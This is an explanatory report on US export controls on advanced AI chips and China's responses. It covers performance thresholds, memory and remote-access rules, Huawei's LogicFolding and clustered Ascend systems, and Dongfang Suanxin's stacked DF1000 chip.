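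Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 change. Its peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's, and a density of about 2.9. Both figures are just below the cut-offs that would have put it in paragraph b. But the H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so it can generate text faster for a single user. For a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, memory bandwidth would limit the H20 to about 57 tokens per second and the H100 to about 48. The H100's extra arithmetic matters more when the chips serve many users at once, because each read from memory is then used for more computation. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

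*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) modelled a large range of chip designs that would comply with the export rules. The best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decoding than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. Limits on arithmetic therefore leave more room for improvement in decoding than in prefill.

They recommend combining TPP with limits on specific architectural features. A regulator wants chips with the same score to perform about equally well, and theoretical compute alone did poorly by that standard. With combined measures, the spread in performance was up to 42.4 times narrower. This figure comes from modelling language-model inference, so it may not carry over to training.

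Ning and Wentzlaff also suggest a better way to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. The current rule relies partly on marketing: it exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, but a buyer can still put it in one. Regulators could instead define gaming chips by features that suit games and make the chip inherently poor at AI, which would remain useful even if a buyer ignored the maker's intent.

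### Limits on memory

The US has since added two controls on memory. Paragraph c of 3A090, added in December 2024, covers HBM shipped before it is packaged with a processor, if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each memory stack in an H100 delivers more than 600 gigabytes per second, so it would have to cover more than 300 square millimetres, about three times its actual area, to fall outside the control.

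HBM is itself a parallel, low-clock technology, since it sends data over a very wide connection instead of running a narrow one at a higher speed. The control measures bandwidth, so it treats both designs the same. Stacking memory does not help a company avoid the control either, because the area counted is that of the package or stack, not the sum of its layers. The area of an eight-layer memory stack is therefore counted only once, although two stacked logic dies would each be counted.

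In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the test for finished chips. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is one form of it. The rule's two examples of eligible chips are the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications.

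| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200's memory is 43% faster. The ceilings are just above the MI325X's specifications, which suggests that officials chose them to fit existing products, much as their predecessors did with the supercomputer limits.

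This was a large relaxation. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it could cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. But eligible chips still need a licence, and the exporter has to meet several conditions. For each product, the total TPP the exporter ships to China and Macau must not exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. A US laboratory with no stake in the deal must also test samples from every shipment.

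The laboratory checks TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of DRAM in the package. The exporter must also report the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have ceilings. Neither depends on die area, so a company cannot get a chip under the ceilings by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon.

### Chips that keep their memory on the die

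Some AI chips store a model's parameters in SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory that sits on the same die as the arithmetic units. The American company Groq sells one such chip, the LPU. It has no HBM, but its on-die memory can deliver 150,000 gigabytes per second, 23 times the January 2026 ceiling. Its bandwidth under the rule could still be zero, because the rule's definition covers only traffic between the chip and DRAM.

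An earlier version of the LPU had a peak of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. That puts it in paragraph a but well under the ceiling of 21,000, so on performance alone it would qualify for case-by-case review, regardless of its memory speed.

The missing bandwidth matters less for Cerebras, another American company, which makes a single processor of about 46,000 square millimetres from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for its third-generation processor. Even if the dense rate were a tenth of that, the TPP at 16 bits would be about 200,000, far over the ceiling.

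On-die memory holds very little data. The earlier LPU had 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters would need more than 300 of these chips. A bandwidth figure without a capacity figure would make such a chip look more useful than it is. The buyer also needs good links between the chips. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report these links but does not limit them.

These chips also weaken the HBM control, since a company that cannot buy HBM could use SRAM instead. But SRAM takes up a lot of room on a logic die, so this would shift the shortage from memory to advanced chip factories. The added SRAM would also lower the chip's performance density, because the rule counts the whole area of a logic die, including the part that only stores data.

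### Counting transistors at the factory

All these formulas rely on someone who knows the chip's specifications and reports them honestly. A factory that makes chips for other companies knows a die's size and manufacturing process, but may have to rely on the customer to say how fast the chip will be. The customer could also be a front for someone else.

In January 2025 US officials responded with a presumption, in a rule that appeared in the Federal Register (2025). When a chip factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, officials presume that the chip belongs in paragraph a and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" here means that it comes from a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or has non-planar transistors. A factory could overcome the presumption in three ways:

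- A designer that the US government has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's TPP and performance density.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that the US government has approved confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

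The factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The result may be well above the true count, but if even that is below the limit, the factory can stop there. In borderline cases, it can use software to estimate the number from the design file.

**This test is stricter on slow, parallel chips than performance density is.** An H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 200-square-millimetre die has about 20 billion transistors and passes. A version with half the clock speed and twice as many units has the same TPP and half the performance density, but it fails because it has about 39 billion transistors. Without HBM, it would pass from 2029.

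Another advantage of the transistor count is that a factory can check it without running the chip. But it is a crude guide to AI performance, since large processors built for other purposes can have just as many transistors. The presumption also does not cover older planar processes, so a company could stack or combine enough planar dies to exceed 30 billion transistors without triggering it, although the TPP threshold would still apply.

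In November 2026 officials narrowed the ways around the presumption for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that they wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere. The change sharply restricted the route through approved packaging companies, which worried the South Korean chip industry. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the options now depend on where the designer is based or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

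### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may therefore still be able to rent one in, say, a Malaysian data centre.

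The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. The data centre's owner may need one too if it starts serving such customers later. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

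A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The equivalent number of H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That many chips would fit into 95 servers and draw about 1 megawatt, excluding networking, storage and cooling. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. So the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and it can cover companies that mainly run models.

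Aggregate TPP avoids the problem with clock speed and die area in the earlier example. A data centre would reach the threshold with 3,000 of the original chips, 3,000 of the larger, slower ones, or 6,000 of the version with half the TPP.

Unlike the old supercomputer controls, the rule counts ordinary networked servers together. Its threshold applies to a whole data centre and to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting one system between two buildings.

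People will probably disagree about what counts as linked. A Chinese company might rent 11,000,000 TPP from each of two unrelated providers and use both for the same training run. Whether this exceeds the threshold could depend on how closely the sites work together, and the providers may not know about each other. TPP is also a rate, so on its own it does not distinguish using 800 H100s for an afternoon from using them for a year.

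The licence requirement still depends on the scores of individual chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers processors in 3A090 and products that contain them, but not HBM on its own. Chips whose TPP or density is too low for either tier therefore seem to remain outside the rule, even if a data centre has enough of them to exceed 12,000,000 TPP many times over.

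## Huawei's LogicFolding and the DF1000, two stacked designs on older processes

The US tries to restrict the chips that Chinese companies design and make at home mainly by controlling key inputs, such as high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the densest transistors. In 2026 two Chinese companies presented stacked designs meant to get around these controls. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, spreads a processor's logic over two layers. The start-up Dongfang Suanxin bonds memory directly onto a processor made on a 14-nanometre process, about three generations behind the one used for the H100.

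### Two kinds of stacking

On a flat chip, signals travel sideways through thin wires, and long wires are slow. Designers speed them up with buffers, small amplifiers along the wire that take up area and use power. The slowest route through the circuit, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. Logic-on-logic stacking splits a block of circuits in two and puts one half above the other, so some long sideways wires become short vertical ones.

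According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, splitting a fast circuit across layers requires hybrid bonding because the solder bumps that connect the layers of an HBM stack are too large and too sparse. Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly and fits far more connections into the same area. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its first folded phone chip has more than 50 million connections between layers. About 5 million of them carry signals, at a combined 125 terabytes per second, which is 37 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. This bandwidth comes from the number of connections, since each signal connection carries only about 200 million bits per second.

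Stacking memory on logic solves a different problem, the limited bandwidth between memory and processor. In a conventional AI chip, data from the memory stacks enters through the edges of the processor die. If the die becomes twice as wide and twice as long, it has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so each arithmetic unit gets half as much data. Memory on top of the die can connect across its whole face, so the number of connections grows as fast as the number of arithmetic units. Stacking logic on logic makes the bandwidth problem worse, because it adds arithmetic units without adding edge.

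### Huawei's folded phone chip

In May, Huawei (2026) presented LogicFolding, its version of logic-on-logic stacking, at a conference in Shanghai as part of what it calls the Tau scaling law. Tau (τ) stands for the time a system spends moving and processing data. The "law" is a design strategy for engineers who can't shrink transistors any further and shorten that time instead. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, saw "little new here", and TSMC has offered a similar stacking technology for years.

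Huawei has a good reason to try it anyway, because its manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's previous phone chip, the Kirin 9030, which found that SMIC's newest process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an older 7-nanometre-class process, but only half as dense as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

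Huawei claims that the Kirin 9050 Pro, the folded successor to the Kirin 9030, has 54% higher transistor density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Stacked chips therefore don't necessarily run slowly. The Kirin 9030's fastest core runs at 2.75 gigahertz, so a 13% increase would bring it to about 3.1. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei was already testing cores at 3.1 and 3.39 gigahertz in June, and that it hopes to reach about 5 gigahertz by 2031.

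The clock speed rose less than the shorter wires might suggest. Huawei says the delay on the critical path fell by more than 30%, which by itself would allow a clock about 43% faster. Presumably other paths, or the phone's power limit, now restrict the clock speed.

The power figure is harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes a 41% reduction in power, but Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) describes a 41% improvement in energy efficiency, which would mean only 29% less energy for the same work. The design may also offer either the lower power or the 13% higher clock, but not both at once. To achieve both, the rest of the power equation (α × C × V²) would have to fall by almost half (0.59 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 0.52), which is unlikely to come from shorter wires alone.

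All these figures come from Huawei, but outsiders can now examine the chip. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that Huawei launched it in September and put it in the Mate 90 Pro Max in October, while the cheaper Mate 90 models use other chips. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi calls the results of a teardown by the reviewers Geekerwan impressive. AMD's V-Cache stacks extra cache on a processor, which is less ambitious than splitting the logic itself.

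### Counting transistors in two layers

Huawei's density claim is a rise from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The consultant Wu Zihao, whom Caixin cites, objects that Huawei weights its count more generously than the standard industry formula does, which inflates the result by 35.7%. Dividing both of Huawei's figures by 1.357 gives:

| Transistors per mm² (millions) | Flat Kirin 9030 | Folded Kirin 9050 Pro | Gain |
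|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's count | 155 | 238 | 54% |
| Standard formula | 114 | 175 | 54% |

The 114 is close to the 113.4 that Ahmad and Wagner measured, so Wu is probably right about the method. The correction doesn't change the 54% gain, because the same factor inflates both figures. But it would be misleading to compare Huawei's 238 with another company's density calculated with the standard formula.

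The larger problem with Huawei's density figure is that it counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner applied this method to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that also stacks logic, and got 460 million transistors per square millimeter for 2026. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million on the same basis. The US export formula adds the areas of both logic dies, so folding a chip would not raise its performance density score the way it raises Huawei's figure.

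The folding is also partial. Huawei says two full layers would hold 310 million transistors per square millimetre, so a chip with a density of 238 million has a second layer over roughly half its area. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fold more of each phone chip over the next few years. Huawei's first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030.

### Heat in a larger chip

A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts. On a die of 137 square millimetres, the size of an earlier Kirin, that is 0.07 watts per square millimetre. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and has a die of 814 square millimetres, which works out to about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. Even after allowing for the power used by its memory, the H100 must dissipate roughly ten times as much heat per square millimetre as the phone chip.

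A second layer of logic doubles the heat without adding surface area for cooling, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper one. To keep total heat constant, each layer must run at half its original power. In the best case, the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock. Power then depends on the cube of the clock speed, so a 21% slower clock is enough (0.79³ ≈ 0.5), and the two layers would do 1.59 times the work of a single layer at the original clock. If the voltage can't fall at all, the clock has to halve, and the second layer adds no throughput.

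Shorter wires allow a faster clock, but heat can require a slower one. The shorter wires seem to have mattered more in Huawei's phone chip. Heat mattered more in Imec's simulation of memory stacked on a GPU, where the fixes included halving the clock. Shorter wires also save some power, which reduces heat, so a folded AI chip could have either a faster or a slower clock than a flat one.

### The DF1000

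Dongfang Suanxin was founded in 2024 and worked in secret until July 2026, according to *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026). Its head is Wei Shaojun, an industry veteran and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The company says it uses only Chinese suppliers.

Wei had proposed a similar design in 2025, which would bond 14-nanometre logic to 18-nanometre DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. He said it would perform 120 trillion operations per second, at 2 trillion per watt. Those figures imply a chip that draws about 60 watts and has an eighth of the H100's arithmetic throughput, but is more efficient than the H100, which performs about 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Wei did not confirm that a working chip existed.

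The DF1000, which the company unveiled on 13 July 2026, is more than four times as powerful on paper. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia’s future challenger?*, gives its specifications as 520 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, and 6.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Its TPP is therefore:

TPP = 520 × 16 = 8,320

That is 53% of the H100's score. The table also includes two planned successors, with figures from ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026).

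| Chip | Status | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | on sale since 2022 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| DF1000 | announced July 2026 | 520 | 8,320 | 6,400 |
| DF2000 | planned for about 2027 | 1,000 | 16,000 | up to 15,000 |
| DF3000 | planned for 2028 | 2,000 | 32,000 | up to 20,000 |

The DF1000 has about half the H100's arithmetic and nearly twice its memory bandwidth, so it should suit decoding much better than prefill. For a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, memory bandwidth would limit it to about 91 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. ServerNews mentions up to 500 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure probably covers several users or several chips, unless the parameters are heavily compressed.

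The extra bandwidth comes from hybrid bonding. The company claims that bonding provides ten times as many vertical connections and five times the bandwidth for the same memory capacity (Mujtaba, 2026, *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*). With that many connections, none of them has to be fast, so the memory can be fairly ordinary.

All the performance figures come from the company. 快科技's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) calls the 520 trillion figure "measured" but doesn't say who measured it or how. ServerNews' list of specifications omits die area, memory capacity and power draw, and without the power draw nobody can check whether the chip reaches the efficiency Wei promised in 2025. It is also a little unclear whether the current chip is meant for training. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) presents the next generation as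 the one for training, but quotes Wei as saying that the current chip is already aimed at it. In July the company said the DF1000 was ready for mass production and that it expected to ship the first chips by the end of the year.

### Can good design make up for old transistors?

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, offers some independent reason to take a 14-nanometre AI chip seriously. It begins by estimating how much a newer process helps. The model divides a workload into work that memory bandwidth limits (bw), work that arithmetic limits (c) and work that delays limit (l). If r is each one's share of the running time and s is how much faster it gets, then:

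speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up the arithmetic 14.5 times, but the model assumes that memory bandwidth stays the same. For a language model, with 64% of the time in arithmetic, 26% in memory and 10% in delays, the result is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Amdahl's law also limits the speedup here. Better transistors don't shorten the memory work, which takes 26% of the original time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic could make the whole job at most about four times faster. This favours the DF1000, because its bonded memory speeds up the memory work.

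The article then models a specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo. A version about as large as an H100 die has a peak of 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Across a standard set of AI tasks, it outperforms the H100 by a factor of 1.4 in inference and 1.1 in training, because it keeps its arithmetic units busier. It runs at 2.4 gigahertz, compared with 1.4 for the H100, so a chip made on an older process can have a faster clock.

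This evidence is limited in several ways. Nobody has built Galileo, and its results come from a simulation with well-behaved software. The comparison uses a 350-watt H100 with a peak of 756 trillion operations per second. The 700-watt version, which peaks at 989 trillion, would probably have erased Galileo's small lead in training. Galileo also lost on one of the training tasks, the language model BERT. It still uses HBM, so it addresses only one of the two shortages that Chinese designers face.

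Galileo makes the DF1000's headline figure of 520 trillion operations per second look plausible. At Galileo's performance per square millimetre, reaching that figure would take about 730 square millimetres of 12-nanometre logic, and somewhat more at 14 nanometres. That is close to the largest die that lithography equipment can print, although the company could also combine several smaller dies.

### How many stacks work

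Large dies are expensive because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI starts from a 137-square-millimetre Kirin chip and assumes a yield of 70%, which corresponds to one defect per 384 square millimetres. It then compares this chip with an 800-square-millimetre AI die made on the same process. The middle row below applies the formula to 400 square millimetres, the approximate size of each logic die in Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950.

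| Die area | One die works | Two stacked dies both work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% |

Before counting bonding failures, half the phone-sized stacks would work, but fewer than one in fifty of the large ones would. This is a strong reason for Huawei to practise on phones, which also sell in the tens of millions and so give its engineers many stacks to learn from.

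The table also shows that two stacked 400-square-millimetre dies have the same 12% yield as one flat 800-square-millimetre die, because they contain the same amount of silicon. Folding a large chip in two therefore lowers yield only through bonding failures. Stacking two full-size dies to get twice the transistors, which a big gain in performance would need, lowers it much more.

A manufacturer could improve these odds by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, so that 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies end up in working stacks. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, which join good and bad dies alike. Designers could also include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones, as Nvidia does. Caixin reports that He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, said the folded Kirin's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's,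 though without giving a figure.

The DF1000 is probably easier to manufacture. Its 14-nanometre process is older and simpler, so it should leave fewer defects, and memory tolerates defects better than logic does. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Tom's Hardware points out that bonding memory to a hot AI processor in large numbers would still be new for China's factories.

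### Which controls stacking gets around

The limits on lithography machines are based on the assumption that a good AI chip needs very dense transistors, and the limits on HBM on the assumption that it needs imported memory stacks. The DF1000 challenges both assumptions. If it performs as claimed, a Chinese factory with a 14-nanometre line and good bonding equipment could make chips with about half the arithmetic throughput of an H100. More factories can do that than can match SMIC's best process, so production would be less concentrated and harder to track. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its best process to another Chinese manufacturer, which would also spread production.

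The export formula covers the DF1000. The chip's TPP of 8,320 is above the main threshold of 4,800, so a foreign factory would need a licence to make it for a Chinese customer.

Making a stacked chip in China still requires tools for stacking. The table shows which of these tools US export controls cover, based on Epoch AI's review. A through-silicon via is a copper-filled hole that carries signals or power through a die to the next layer.

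| Step | Controlled? |
|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias | Partly: Lam Research's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the vias with copper | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding one whole wafer to another | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | No |
| Checking alignment and looking for defects | No |

Epoch AI concludes that China can buy most of what it needs to stack two layers, and that export controls begin to matter at three or more, when signals have to pass through a middle layer. But 快科技 describes the DF1000 as having three layers. If that is right and the chip reaches mass production, its maker has found a way to do the controlled steps too, at least for memory.

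Controlling the bonding machines is the obvious next step, but it would be difficult. The main suppliers include Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, so the United States would need help from both governments. Hybrid bonding also has many ordinary uses, such as making camera sensors. China may already be stockpiling the machines. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers provided 45% of Besi's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. A control on bonding tools could easily come too late, as a control on network equipment came too late to stop the clusters of the 1990s.

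### Why Huawei is still likely to trail

Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even with stacking. Stacking multiplies the density a process already has, and Nvidia can stack too. Its Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly combine two layers of logic from a 1.6-nanometre-class process, giving more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's AI chip of that year, the Ascend 970, will probably have a single layer with about 137 million per square millimetre.

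Until 2030, Huawei has to improve its AI chips mainly by putting more silicon in each package. On Huawei's own schedule, the Ascend 970 will be its first chip to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. Even if Huawei reaches its 2031 goal of a density equivalent to 1.4 nanometres, the transistors will still be 5-nanometre class. Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less power-efficient and more expensive than one made on a real 1.4-nanometre process.

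This forecast seems solid for the performance of individual chips but less certain for the number of chips China can make, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI treats HBM as the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026, and the substitute it considers in most detail is LPDDR, a much slower memory common in phones. Bonded DRAM that delivers 6.4 terabytes per second would be a far better substitute, if Dongfang Suanxin or anyone else can produce it in large quantities.

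## Huawei's large systems of weaker chips

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds or thousands of them into one machine. A limit on each chip's performance does not capture the parallelism this adds, because it is between chips rather than inside a chip, where extra cores and stacked layers add it.

CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for networking equipment. CloudMatrix is the name of a cloud service, and Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, calls the hardware the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers were using more than 1,000 large systems with the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

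### Five weak chips for each strong one

Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. The table uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
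| Peak 16-bit rate per chip (trillion operations per second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.3 |
| Peak 16-bit rate of the system | 180,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Optical transceivers | none between chips in the rack | 6,912 | – |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

Nvidia lists 360,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the rack, but that rate is for sparse matrices and is twice the dense rate in the table.

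CloudMatrix does 67% more arithmetic using almost four times the power, so each operation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the ratio slightly higher, at 2.5. They argue that the extra energy use matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

Replacing one fast arithmetic unit with two slow ones saved power in the earlier example, but Huawei's extra parallelism uses more power because its chips come from an older process and need a much larger network. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a machine that fills 16 racks needs optical links. The transceivers on each link, which turn electrical signals into light and back, use power and sometimes fail. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, and Patel and colleagues blame the cost,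 power use and unreliability of its optics.

Accounts of the CloudMatrix network differ. Tom's Hardware lists each transceiver's speed as 800 gigabits per second, while Patel and colleagues list 400. Both describe the network as fully optical, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses copper inside each rack.

### How communication limits a large system

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much bigger. Xu planned for it to have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, covering 1,000 square metres and reaching about 8 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) reports that the version Huawei showed in July had only 1,024 chips.

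A model too large for one chip has to be split across many, which must exchange results before they can continue. Suppose that in each step of a training run, the chips calculate for 90 milliseconds and wait for data for 10. If two half-speed chips replace each original chip, the calculation still takes 90 milliseconds, but twice as many chips have to exchange results. If the wait grows to 30 milliseconds, each step takes 120 milliseconds instead of 100. The new system then does 17% less work in the same time, even though its peak rate is unchanged.

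How much the wait grows depends on the network. Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, which means each of its 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others even when all are sending at once. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to 100 gigabytes per second per chip. CloudMatrix's non-blocking network provides about 400 gigabytes per second per chip, but it covers all 384 chips. Relative to each chip's arithmetic speed, that is more bandwidth than Nvidia provides, so communication is not an obvious weakness of CloudMatrix.

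It is more of a problem for the SuperPoD. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, so it connects them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Distant chips have to share links, which can become congested. Huawei's advertised bandwidth is the amount of data each chip can put into the network, and much less may reach a distant chip. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, a more useful figure that measures how much data can pass between two halves of the system at once.

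These systems suit workloads that keep most of their heavy traffic between neighbouring chips or send only small messages. One example is running a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") but uses only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run. Epoch AI cites Huawei's claim that 96% of the messages are two bytes long, so how fast the system handles messages matters more than the bandwidth of its links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's models this way. Nvidia's rack is also good at this job, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the rack's network, where every chip is one hop from every other.

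Training seems to be harder. Xu projects that the next system, the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 SuperPoD, will have 3.75 times the peak rate of the Atlas 950 and run inference 4.1 times as fast, but train only 3.2 times as fast. Communication is a plausible reason for the difference, although Xu doesn't say which models the figures are for. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia because even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

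### Three ways to measure the same machine

H100-equivalents put different chips on a common scale:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak rate per chip ÷ peak rate of an H100

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit rates where it can. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. A full SuperPoD is therefore about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Nvidia could match that peak rate with 23 of its racks.

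The older Ascend 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates, which gives a ratio of 780 ÷ 989 = 0.79. By this measure, Huawei's newer chip is weaker than its older one. Huawei reduced the logic area in each package from about 1,330 to 800 square millimetres, probably to improve yields.

The next table shows each system's chip count, the score of each chip under the US export formula, and two totals.

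| System | Chips | TPP per chip | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 40,000 | 2.9 million | 180 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 12,500 | 4.8 million | 300 |
| Atlas 950, July 2026 version | 1,024 | 8,000 | 8.2 million | 520 |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8,000 | 65.5 million | 4,100 |

A per-chip limit treats Nvidia's rack as the most sensitive system. Its chips score almost twice the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 for exports to China, while all of Huawei's chips are well below it. But the Nvidia rack has the lowest total. **A limit on each chip can rank these systems in the opposite order from a limit on their combined performance.**

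Officials wrote the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP with exported chips in mind, but it also works as a point of comparison for these four systems. Only the full SuperPoD exceeds it alone. Five Nvidia racks, three CloudMatrix systems or two of the smaller Atlas systems would be needed to cross it.

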